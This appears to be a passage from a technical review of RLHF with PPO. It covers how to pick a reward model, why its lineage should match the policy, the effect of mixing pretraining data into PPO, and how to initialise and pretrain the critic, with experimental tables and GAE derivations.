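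Each of the three policies had a different best reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, its gains in gold reward were the smallest or second smallest. The choice of reward model depended less on the policy for three larger policies of about 3 billion parameters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the top RewardBench score, did best for all of them, though for one its lead was within the error. The RewardBench 2 PPO runs, covered in the next section, are also relevant to matching a reward model to a policy.

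### Errors that do little harm

In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, an overlapping group (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy on a wider set of reward models. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They report similar results with GRPO. Wen's group found a much higher correlation of 0.61 under PPO. The choice of algorithm may partly explain the difference, but so may the reward models, which differed in many ways besides label noise.

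Shang and colleagues explain the weak correlation by showing that different ranking errors have different effects on training. Suppose the policy produces the best response, worth 1, with probability 0.01, a mediocre response, worth 0.8, with probability 0.20, and bad responses, worth −1, the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.62. Probability times advantage (reward minus the average) is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so training on the true rewards raises the mediocre response about 18 times as fast. Once the policy produces the mediocre response nearly always, the average is close to 0.8 and the gradient is too small for much further progress. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 prevents this, because only the best response then has a positive advantage.

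Other errors make no difference, because training pushes down a response that scores below the policy's average whether the score is slightly or badly wrong. The same paper therefore proposes harm-aware accuracy, which counts a misranked pair as an error only if the rejected response also scores at least as high as the policy's average for that prompt. This usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4. It fits the earlier PPO finding about top and middling responses, because in both cases the harmful errors are among responses that the reward model scores highly.

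Generative reward models write out a judgement before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between the accuracy of their verdicts and the quality of policies trained with them, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required sound reasoning. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and any measure predicts poorly over so narrow a range. For PPO, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its own test, which judges responses by individual users' preferences, tracks policy quality better than accuracy on other benchmarks does.

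### A test procedure

No single number is reliable enough to choose a reward model, but the cheap tests can eliminate most candidates before any PPO run.

1. Sample responses from the starting policy to prompts in the PPO training set. Razin's group used 500 prompts with 10 responses each. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) took 16 per prompt, at the same temperature and length limit as in training. Those settings should match, because a lower temperature makes the responses more alike and the reward variance smaller.

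2. Have people, or a strong judge model unrelated to the candidates, rank the responses to each prompt. Measure each candidate's accuracy on pairs of top and middling responses, and again on human-labelled pairs written by other models. Compare the weakest categories as well as the averages. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so smaller differences shouldn't decide anything.

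3. Discard the clearly less accurate candidates, and put the rest on a common scale by fitting a temperature to each.

4. Compute the variance of the scores within each prompt, average it over prompts, and divide by the variance of all the scores together. Check individual prompts too, since those with almost no variance will teach the policy almost nothing. Where a score combines several criteria, measure each one separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* found lower variance in the combined score than in any of its component categories. Between candidates of similar accuracy, prefer the one with more variance. High variance is no reason to keep an inaccurate one.

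5. Run best-of-n sampling with increasing n, and have the judge rate the selected responses. If quality falls as n grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to bad responses. Passing this test is weaker evidence. Frick and colleagues argue that the best of 32 samples moves about as far from the starting policy as PPO does, but its KL divergence is at most 2.5, far less than PPO reached in Xu and colleagues' runs.

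6. Run PPO with the two or three remaining candidates, using more than one random seed, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Short runs are enough to reject a reward model that teaches too slowly, but at least one run should go to the planned length. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542 by then.

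## Choosing the policy's starting point and matching the reward model to it

A reward model that trains one policy well can train another badly, so developers need to choose the two together. In a PPO experiment with 17 reward models, the three with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the weakest policies. All three had started from a different post-trained model than the policy.

### What the starting policy determines

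PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 256,000 samples, or about eight for each of 31,000 prompts. If the starting policy gives a certain response to a prompt once in 1,000 samples, the chance that it appears in eight samples is about 0.8%. PPO can still make that response more likely by reinforcing similar behaviour on other prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, but it can't reinforce behaviour that the policy never shows.

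The starting policy usually serves as the reference policy too. Suppose one SFT model gives a response 10% of the time, another gives it 1% of the time, and the reward model scores all other responses to the prompt equally. With the same reward model and $\beta$, the optimal policy's odds of giving that response are 11 times higher when the first model is the reference.

The choice of starting policy also determines which responses the reward model has to score accurately. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty encourages exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on one kind of response, and it also keeps the policy close to responses that the reward model saw in training. The penalty can only keep the policy close to those responses if the reward model's training data resemble the starting policy's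 responses. Otherwise, it keeps the policy close to responses that the reward model scored unreliably from the beginning.

### Starting without supervised fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether PPO needs supervised fine-tuning at all. Their usual starting policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA, fine-tuned for two epochs on a million instruction examples. When they started PPO from the pretrained model instead, its language modelling ability deteriorated severely and its rewards stayed below the fine-tuned policy's. They concluded that PPO must start from a competent dialogue model.

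That was one small model from 2023, but a more recent experiment points to the same problem. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce models of business processes, using group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. Without SFT on the task, the policy's score for correct syntax settled at 0.664, well below the worst result with SFT. According to the paper, the sampled responses were all so poor that ranking them produced mostly noise. The starting policy had already been through general instruction tuning, so a model that chats well may still need SFT on the kind of output that PPO is meant to improve.

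The exact SFT recipe may matter less. Ouyang and colleagues compared starting policies trained on human demonstrations for one or two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data mixed in. They found that only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings after PPO, and they describe PPO as fairly insensitive to these choices. They used two epochs and the 10% mix for InstructGPT. Their SFT baseline was a separate model trained for 16 epochs.

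### Mixing pretraining data into PPO

PPO can damage abilities that the starting policy already had. To limit this in InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text during PPO:

$$J_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part, $J_{\text{KL}}$, is the usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty. In the second, $\gamma$ is the weight of the pretraining text, set to 27.8 for all model sizes. Each PPO sample came with eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, each given a few worked examples in the prompt.

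| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mix recovered most of what PPO had lost and hardly changed how much annotators liked the responses. But it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69% for the largest model and from 52% to 29% for the smallest.

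When Ouyang and colleagues instead strengthened the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ to 2.0, 100 times its default, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy still didn't fully recover its performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to PPO's prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

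Zheng and colleagues also found that mixing pretraining data into PPO training reduced the damage to a Chinese model's exam scores. Such losses still occur with newer algorithms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B with RLOO lowered its score from 59.6 to 47.0 on IFEval, a test of how well models follow precise instructions.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

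In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative PPO experiment on matching a reward model to a policy. They tested whether a higher score on their benchmark leads to a better policy. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

Malik and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had built from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it with PPO against 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data and $\beta = 0.05$. They scored each policy by its average on nine tasks and reported its best intermediate checkpoint. The starting policy averaged 54.1, while Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained with DPO on the same preference data, averaged 60.3.

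All 17 reward models descended from Llama 3.1 8B and used the policy's tokenizer, but their starting models had received different post-training. Twelve started from Tulu 3 models and trained on data that included the Tulu preferences. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version. Two started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but trained only on preference data from the Skywork project. The last column gives the average score when each reward model chose the best of 16 responses from the starting policy. These scores cover a different set of tasks from the PPO results, so the two aren't comparable.

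| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, nine models | Tulu, some with Skywork | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
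| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

For the matched reward models, the benchmark separates bad from adequate but predicts little beyond that. The three with benchmark scores of 42.0 or less produced clearly worse policies. Malik and colleagues had deliberately flipped preference labels to obtain some very poor reward models. The nine with benchmark scores of 49.8 or more produced policies that level off at about the DPO model's score. The best policy, which scored 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of those nine.

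The Llama-based reward models improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the nine matched ones. The best of the three did no better than the matched model that scored 42.0. Their preference data can't explain the smaller gains, because matched reward models trained on the same data did well. The match doesn't have to be exact, since two of the nine started from the final Tulu 3 model, which had been trained further after SFT.

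The two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to prompts that differed from those used in PPO. But the Tulu data also include responses written by the starting policy, so these models were trained on neither the PPO prompts nor the policy's own style of response. Skywork data did no harm when combined with Tulu data.

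### Possible reasons for the gap

Unfamiliar responses could explain the Llama-based reward models' poor results under PPO, but these models judged the starting policy's responses well. They chose better among 16 of its samples than any of the other 14 reward models did, and their training data had included responses from that policy. They could still have misjudged responses less typical of the starting policy, since PPO can move a policy further from its starting point than best-of-16 sampling can. But the PPO results come from each run's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved substantially before deteriorating would probably still have scored well. Such errors would therefore have had to take effect early in training to explain the poor results.

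One such error could be a bias towards responses from related language models. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favoured responses from the model they had been trained from or its relatives. During PPO, a Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the policy for sounding like Llama, even if its answers did not improve. However, no experiment has connected this small preference to the PPO results.

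Low reward variance would explain why the same reward models did well at best-of-16 and badly under PPO, because it slows PPO without changing which response scores highest. The small gains under PPO are consistent with this explanation, but also with a policy that moved far from its starting point without getting better at the tasks. Malik and colleagues don't report the reward variance or the KL divergence for these runs, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

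A difference in score scale could have a similar effect. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with mismatched reward models at $\beta = 0.0325$, and the gap remained. For the optimal policy, lowering $\beta$ to this value is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5, so it would correct only a modest difference in scale, and only if the scores had been too small. The nine matched reward models provide better evidence against this explanation. Their learning rates differed by a factor of up to 20 and they were trained for one to three epochs, which probably gave their scores quite different scales, yet their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other.

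The experiment therefore shows a large gap without identifying its cause. It also used only one starting policy, and every reward model from another lineage was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Those reward models might give poor results with any policy. Testing them on a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy, alongside Tulu-based reward models, would distinguish this explanation from a lineage mismatch.

Other PPO results suggest that a shared starting point for the reward model and policy helps but isn't essential. InstructGPT's reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, while its policies started from versions fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found similar results when the reward model started from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model. However, their annotators had mostly compared responses from the SFT models, so the reward model was trained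 on the kind of text the policy would write.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used PPO to train several policies against POLAR, a family of reward models first trained to distinguish between different policies' responses. A Llama 3.1 policy improved by an average of 9.0% across 20 benchmarks. One family of reward models is unlikely to share its post-training with every policy, so PPO can evidently work without matching the reward model to the policy, though a matched reward model might have done better.

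### Varying reward model size, data and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the lineage fixed and varied other parts of the pipeline. Their policy was Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, and their reward models started from Tulu 2 13B or 70B. They trained the reward models on either about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or about 260,000 pairs from a mix of six datasets. All of these PPO runs used UltraFeedback prompts.

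| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K (mathematics) after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The starting policy averaged 56.8 overall, and training with each reward model raised that average. Beyond that, the results level off much as they do in RewardBench 2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, and the 70B model's clearest advantage with UltraFeedback data was in mathematics.

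The preference dataset made a bigger difference. Ivison and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on five datasets, with 13B reward models. The PPO policies' average scores went from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena conversations to 62.2 with UltraFeedback, a much wider range than in the table. The prompts changed along with the preferences, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average.

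Another experiment changed only the PPO prompts, to target mathematics. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the 70B reward models raised the policy's accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, although the mathematics prompts were closer to the test. Ivison and colleagues suspect this reward model generalised poorly to prompts it hadn't seen in training, which would also fit the Skywork results in RewardBench 2. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general-purpose set slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models.

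Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise the rewards, and they found PPO "quite robust" to differences in the reward models' output ranges. This is further evidence that score scale isn't the main cause of the RewardBench 2 gap. The best $\beta$ still depended on the reward model. Lowering it from 0.05 towards 0.025 clearly hurt the policy trained with the 13B reward model, but the policy trained with the 70B model did best at an intermediate value, and they used 0.0325 for it.

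Nearly all these results come from one family of models. Lambert, a co-author of the study, reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the team had less success when it first tried PPO on base models other than Llama 2.

### Reusing the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the checkpoint. In their experiment, with both datasets combined, the best reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and the best built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. A developer going by benchmark score would have chosen Llama as the reward model's starting point, and the resulting policies would have been about five points worse than those trained with the Tulu-based reward models.

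The reward model should start from the SFT model that PPO will train, or from a later version of it, and reuse the published preference data and loss. The preference data should cover the prompts planned for PPO and include some of the policy's own responses. If the published data lack these prompts or responses, a strong language model can label new pairs, as GPT-4o did for the Tulu data. A long search over learning rates is probably unnecessary, because they made little difference among the nine matched reward models.

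The extra training takes little time compared with PPO itself. Ivison and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train a 13B reward model and three days to run PPO with it. A developer who still prefers a published checkpoint can do one short PPO run with it and another with a matched reward model, then compare the two policies on real tasks. Best-of-n sampling can't replace that comparison, because the Llama-based reward models ranked highest under best-of-n sampling.

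## Initialising the critic

Many developers start PPO's critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks read text and output a number. But the Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model's output only at the last token of a response, so the copy starts with arbitrary predictions everywhere else. The amount of harm these predictions do depends on response length and the PPO setting $\lambda$.

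### From rewards to advantages

PPO code usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before the policy writes token $t$, and $R_t$ that token's reward, including the KL penalty. The code first compares neighbouring predictions:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

This error is positive if the token's reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and RLHF code usually sets it to 1. After the last token $T$ there is nothing left to predict, so $V_{T+1}=0$. The code then works backwards from the end of the response, adding a share of the later errors to each token's own:

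$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

For example, a three-token response has a final reward of 1, no KL penalty and a discount of 1. The critic's initial predictions are −1, −0.5 and 0.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Error δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

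At $\lambda = 0.95$, for example, the first token's advantage is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 1.45 = 1.88$. If the policy always scores 1 on this prompt, the response was no better than usual, so all three advantages should be 0. The values in the last two columns then come entirely from the critic's errors.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, collecting the terms gives

$$A_t = \Big[\lambda^{T-t}\, r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1} V_{t+k}\Big] - V_t,$$

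where $r$ is the final reward. The bracket is a weighted average of the final reward and the critic's later predictions, and the weights add up to 1.

An error in $V_t$ only adds noise, like an arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores, because the critic predicts $V_t$ before the policy picks token $t$ and the error shifts every possible token's advantage equally. The predictions in the bracket come after the token, so their errors can differ between tokens and can push the policy consistently in the wrong direction. At $\lambda = 1$ the bracket contains only the final reward, which removes this bias but makes the advantages noisier.

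### Why long responses suffer more

The final reward's direct weight in the bracket shrinks with distance from the end:

| Tokens still to come | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 100% |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of a token 100 places from the end depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic predicts −5 at every point in an unfinished response. The policy can stop now and score −1, or write 100 more tokens and score 1. Stopping has an advantage of $-1-(-5) = 4$. Continuing has an advantage of only about 0.04, because the later predictions of −5 outweigh the final reward. PPO therefore favours the shorter response, even though it scores lower. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 4 for stopping and 6 for continuing, so PPO favours the better response.

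The critic is usually trained to predict the $\lambda$-return. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it mostly learns to match its own later predictions, so information about the final reward spreads back only about 20 tokens at a time. If the critic is trained with $\lambda = 1$, the target at every token is the final reward.

### What a copied critic predicts

A critic copied from the reward model starts out predicting the negative values that Huang and colleagues found before the end marker. In their example summary, the reward model outputs −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 just before the end marker, and 0.65 at the end marker, which is the summary's score. With $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, a critic starting with these values would give the second token an advantage of 5.5 and the end marker an advantage of 0.4, even though the second token was unremarkable.

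The preference loss applies only to the reward model's output at the last token, so it doesn't require outputs at earlier tokens to be low. Those earlier outputs depend on how training on the last token happens to change the shared parameters. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven ordinary reward models on half-finished responses. The models scored the better of two responses higher 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token.

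The main alternative is to start from the SFT model with a new output layer. Its initial predictions are also uninformative, but they can be small. Huang and colleagues draw the weights of a new reward head from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. If the hidden state's entries are about 1 in size, the initial outputs have a spread of about 1. With a standard deviation of $1/(d+1)$ and $d = 2{,}048$, the spread is about 0.02, so the critic initially predicts nearly zero everywhere.

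Zero is a reasonable initial prediction for the critic only if the reward model's scores are centred. The largest reward model of Huang and colleagues had an average validation score of 4.8 before centring, so a critic that predicts zero would make nearly every early advantage positive. If the developer rescales the reward, for example by halving the scores, the outputs of a critic copied from the reward model need the same rescaling.

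### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The early comparisons used PPO with learned rewards on older models. Zheng and colleagues tried initialising the critic of their 7-billion-parameter chat policy from the reward model and from the SFT model with a random output layer. The two converged to similar results and differed mainly in numerical stability early in training. In another run, they trained the critic alone until its prediction loss was close to zero before updating the policy. Training was steadier, which they attribute to better advantage estimates. They recommend this pretraining in place of a learning-rate warm-up, and their final recipe applies it to a copy of the reward model.

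This is less contradictory than it sounds, since pretraining the critic can make a run smoother without changing its final result. However, the evidence is training curves, which can look alike even when the policies differ in quality.

In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared critics initialised from the reward model and from the SFT model, with $\lambda = 0.99$, and found a lasting difference. The critic initialised from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations. After about 20 iterations its loss was consistently lower, and the policy earned higher rewards. They suggest that its early loss was higher because scoring a finished response is a different task from predicting the reward midway, and that it later benefited from what the reward model had already learned about response quality.

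In the InternLM2 recipe, the critic starts with the reward model's weights, except those of the output layer. If the comparison did the same, the benefit came from the reward model's internal representations rather than its predictions. The recipe then trains the critic for 50 iterations with the policy frozen, but Cai and colleagues don't say whether the critics in the comparison also had this phase. The higher reward they report is the score that PPO was maximising, so it doesn't establish that the responses were better.

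The training loss for their reward model also included a penalty that grows without limit as a score approaches −5 or 5, which kept scores between those values. They added it to avoid retuning PPO for each new reward model, but it also helps the critic by fixing the range of values it must learn.

Huang and colleagues also copied the reward model and argue that this improves the policy's first gradients, but they didn't compare it with other initialisations. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even at $\lambda = 0.95$ the final reward kept at least 7% of its weight at the first token. Short responses may be one reason a simple copy worked well enough in early RLHF.

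### Reward models that predict their own final score

A more direct remedy is to change the reward model's training so that its earlier outputs mean something. Nikulkov calls this temporally coherent reward modelling. Let $r_t$ be the output after token $t$ and $r_T$ the final score. The method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, for both the chosen and the rejected response:

$$0.01\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_T]\big)^2 \;+\; 0.1\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_{t+1}]\big)^2$$

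As before, sg marks a value that the training code treats as a constant, so earlier outputs move towards later ones but not the reverse. The average minimises squared error, so the first penalty trains each output to equal the average final score of responses that begin the same way. A critic should predict this same average, and the penalty has the same form as critic training with $\lambda = 1$. The second penalty matches critic training with $\lambda = 0$, which moves each prediction towards the next.

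The table compares ordinary and coherent reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, minus a tenth held out for testing. The last column shows the typical distance between earlier outputs and the final score, calculated from Nikulkov's mean squared differences.

| Base model | Training | Accuracy at the last token | Accuracy halfway | Distance from the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
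| Qwen3 1.7B | Ordinary | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Coherent | 86.5% | 57.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherent | 92.5% | 84.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Coherent | 93.6% | 88.9% | 0.6 |

The larger models become much more accurate at the halfway point and lose no accuracy at the end. How much they improve depends on the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's halfway accuracy rose only from 53% to 66%. The penalties also need small weights. With the first penalty alone, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut last-token accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%.

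Nikulkov then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. In the baseline, an ordinary reward model supplied both the reward and the critic's starting weights. The other runs used a coherent reward model, with a critic that was either fully trainable, frozen, or frozen apart from a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). A separate reward model gave all these policies similar scores on held-out prompts. A language model judge preferred the policy trained with the LoRA critic in 33.7% of comparisons and the baseline in 34.3%. The frozen version doesn't need a separate critic, and it cut peak GPU memory from 75 to 55 GB and the time per step by 19%.

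The coherent model therefore saved resources without improving the policy. The baseline's critic, an ordinary copy with no pretraining, took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, but it did no lasting damage over responses of up to 1,024 tokens. However, these runs were an easy test of the copy because they used $\lambda = 1$, where a wrong critic adds noise but no bias.

Contrary to the usual advice, freezing the policy for 25 steps while the ordinary critic trained gave a worse policy than training both from the start. Nikulkov attributes this to the frozen steps wasting data, about 25,000 responses here, that could have improved the policy. The comparison counts all the data used for pretraining against a single run, so it doesn't show that a pretrained critic leads to a worse policy after the same number of policy updates.

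Whether the critic can stay frozen also depends on where the code applies the KL penalty. Nikulkov put the penalty in the loss, so the critic only had to predict the reward model's score. In standard PPO the penalty is part of the reward, so the critic must also predict future penalties. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an expected log-ratio of 20 over the rest of the response, the correct prediction is one point below the expected score. A frozen copy can't learn to account for the penalties, so standard PPO needs a critic that keeps training.

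### Value pretraining for long reasoning

The strongest evidence for pretraining the critic comes from ByteDance's work on mathematics, where responses are thousands of tokens long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B with PPO on competition problems. A program scored each answer 1 or −1, and there was no KL penalty. With a critic initialised from a reward model and $\lambda = 0.95$, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. Advantages were largest for the earliest tokens, as in the three-token example.

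Yuan and colleagues trace this to low predictions early in the response, and conclude that PPO came to favour early tokens and so shorter responses. Large advantages for early tokens wouldn't be enough by themselves, since a shift shared by every possible token at a position averages out. Low predictions after a token explain the effect more specifically, because they make continuing look worse than stopping. A critic copied from the reward model is also less accurate here than in RLHF, where the same reward model at least supplies the final reward.

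The VC-PPO method makes two changes. Before PPO, the frozen policy generates responses and the critic trains on those responses' final rewards. During PPO, the critic trains with $\lambda = 1$ while the policy's advantages use a smaller $\lambda$. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Critic pretraining | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
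|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | No critic | – | 35.8% |

Once the critic is accurate, a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 helps because the drop in noise outweighs the remaining bias. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any critic's predictions without adding bias. That is true of the prediction subtracted at the current token, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, later predictions also remain in the advantage estimate and can bias it, so the critic needs pretraining.

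The best length of pretraining is less certain. In shorter runs, accuracy was 20.6% after 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting beyond 100 steps, but on such a small test, differences of this size could also be noise. The critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly, which they interpret as the critic first learning the range of the rewards and then learning which tokens lead to correct answers. Stopping as soon as the loss levels off may therefore miss the more useful learning.

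Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built on this method in *VAPO*, which makes seven changes to PPO, and tested removing each one. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, and plain PPO scored 5. Removing value pretraining, which started from a reward model and lasted 50 steps, caused by far the largest drop, to 11. Removing the separate $\lambda$ for the critic lowered the score to 33.

Another of the changes sets the policy's $\lambda$ from the response's length $l$:

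$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This rule gives 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Using a fixed value lowered the score to 45. The rule stretches the policy's horizon in proportion to the response's length, but the final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token. That weight is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, or two billionths when $\alpha = 0.05$. *VAPO* therefore relies almost completely on the critic for most of a response, which helps explain why an untrained critic was so damaging.

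### What to pretrain on

Later work has made pretraining a common step in PPO for reasoning and agents. Developers often track it with explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the reward that actually followed. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. In *T1* (2026), which used PPO to train agents that work in a computer terminal, an untrained critic started at −33.6, so its errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards. It was below zero for 30 of the 58 steps logged. After one epoch of pretraining, a critic stayed between 0.71 and 0.86. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar start, −32, for PPO on mathematics, and it took 800 steps to reach about 0.55.

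A critic that is accurate on the starting policy's responses may become less accurate as the policy changes. *Le Critique* (2026) suggests pretraining the critic on responses from several policies, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this with a 35-billion-parameter model in *S3AC* (2026). Only 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% for the policy after 1,600 steps. A critic trained only on the early responses can learn to predict that long answers are wrong.

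Shen and colleagues found that pretraining the critic on responses from policies of different strengths made it more accurate early in training and led to a better final policy. The two critics they compared also trained on different amounts of data, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. They updated the policy with CISPO, which clips differently from PPO, and used a program to check the answers. They set $\lambda$ by *VAPO*'s rule with $\alpha = 1.5$, so the final reward has about half its weight at the first token.

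In a separate test of the new output layer, reducing the standard deviation of its initial weights from 0.01 to $1/(d+1)$ lowered the critic's average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. By the end of pretraining, the losses were 0.24 and 0.21 respectively, so the smaller initial weights mostly save training time.

Pretraining the critic has another benefit when it shares a network with the policy, which some developers do to save memory. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained such a model with PPO to use search tools. Without critic pretraining, the critic's early gradients damaged the shared network, and accuracy on a question-answering test was about 9 points lower.

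### Starting a critic for RLHF

No published experiment combines learned rewards, long responses and a controlled test of pretraining under PPO. The length problem still applies to ordinary chat, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ the final reward's direct weight is below 1% for tokens 100 or more from the end of the response. Training the critic with $\lambda = 1$ adds no overhead. For the policy, $\lambda = 1$ is safer if the critic hasn't been pretrained, and 0.95 to 0.99 is worth trying once the critic is accurate.

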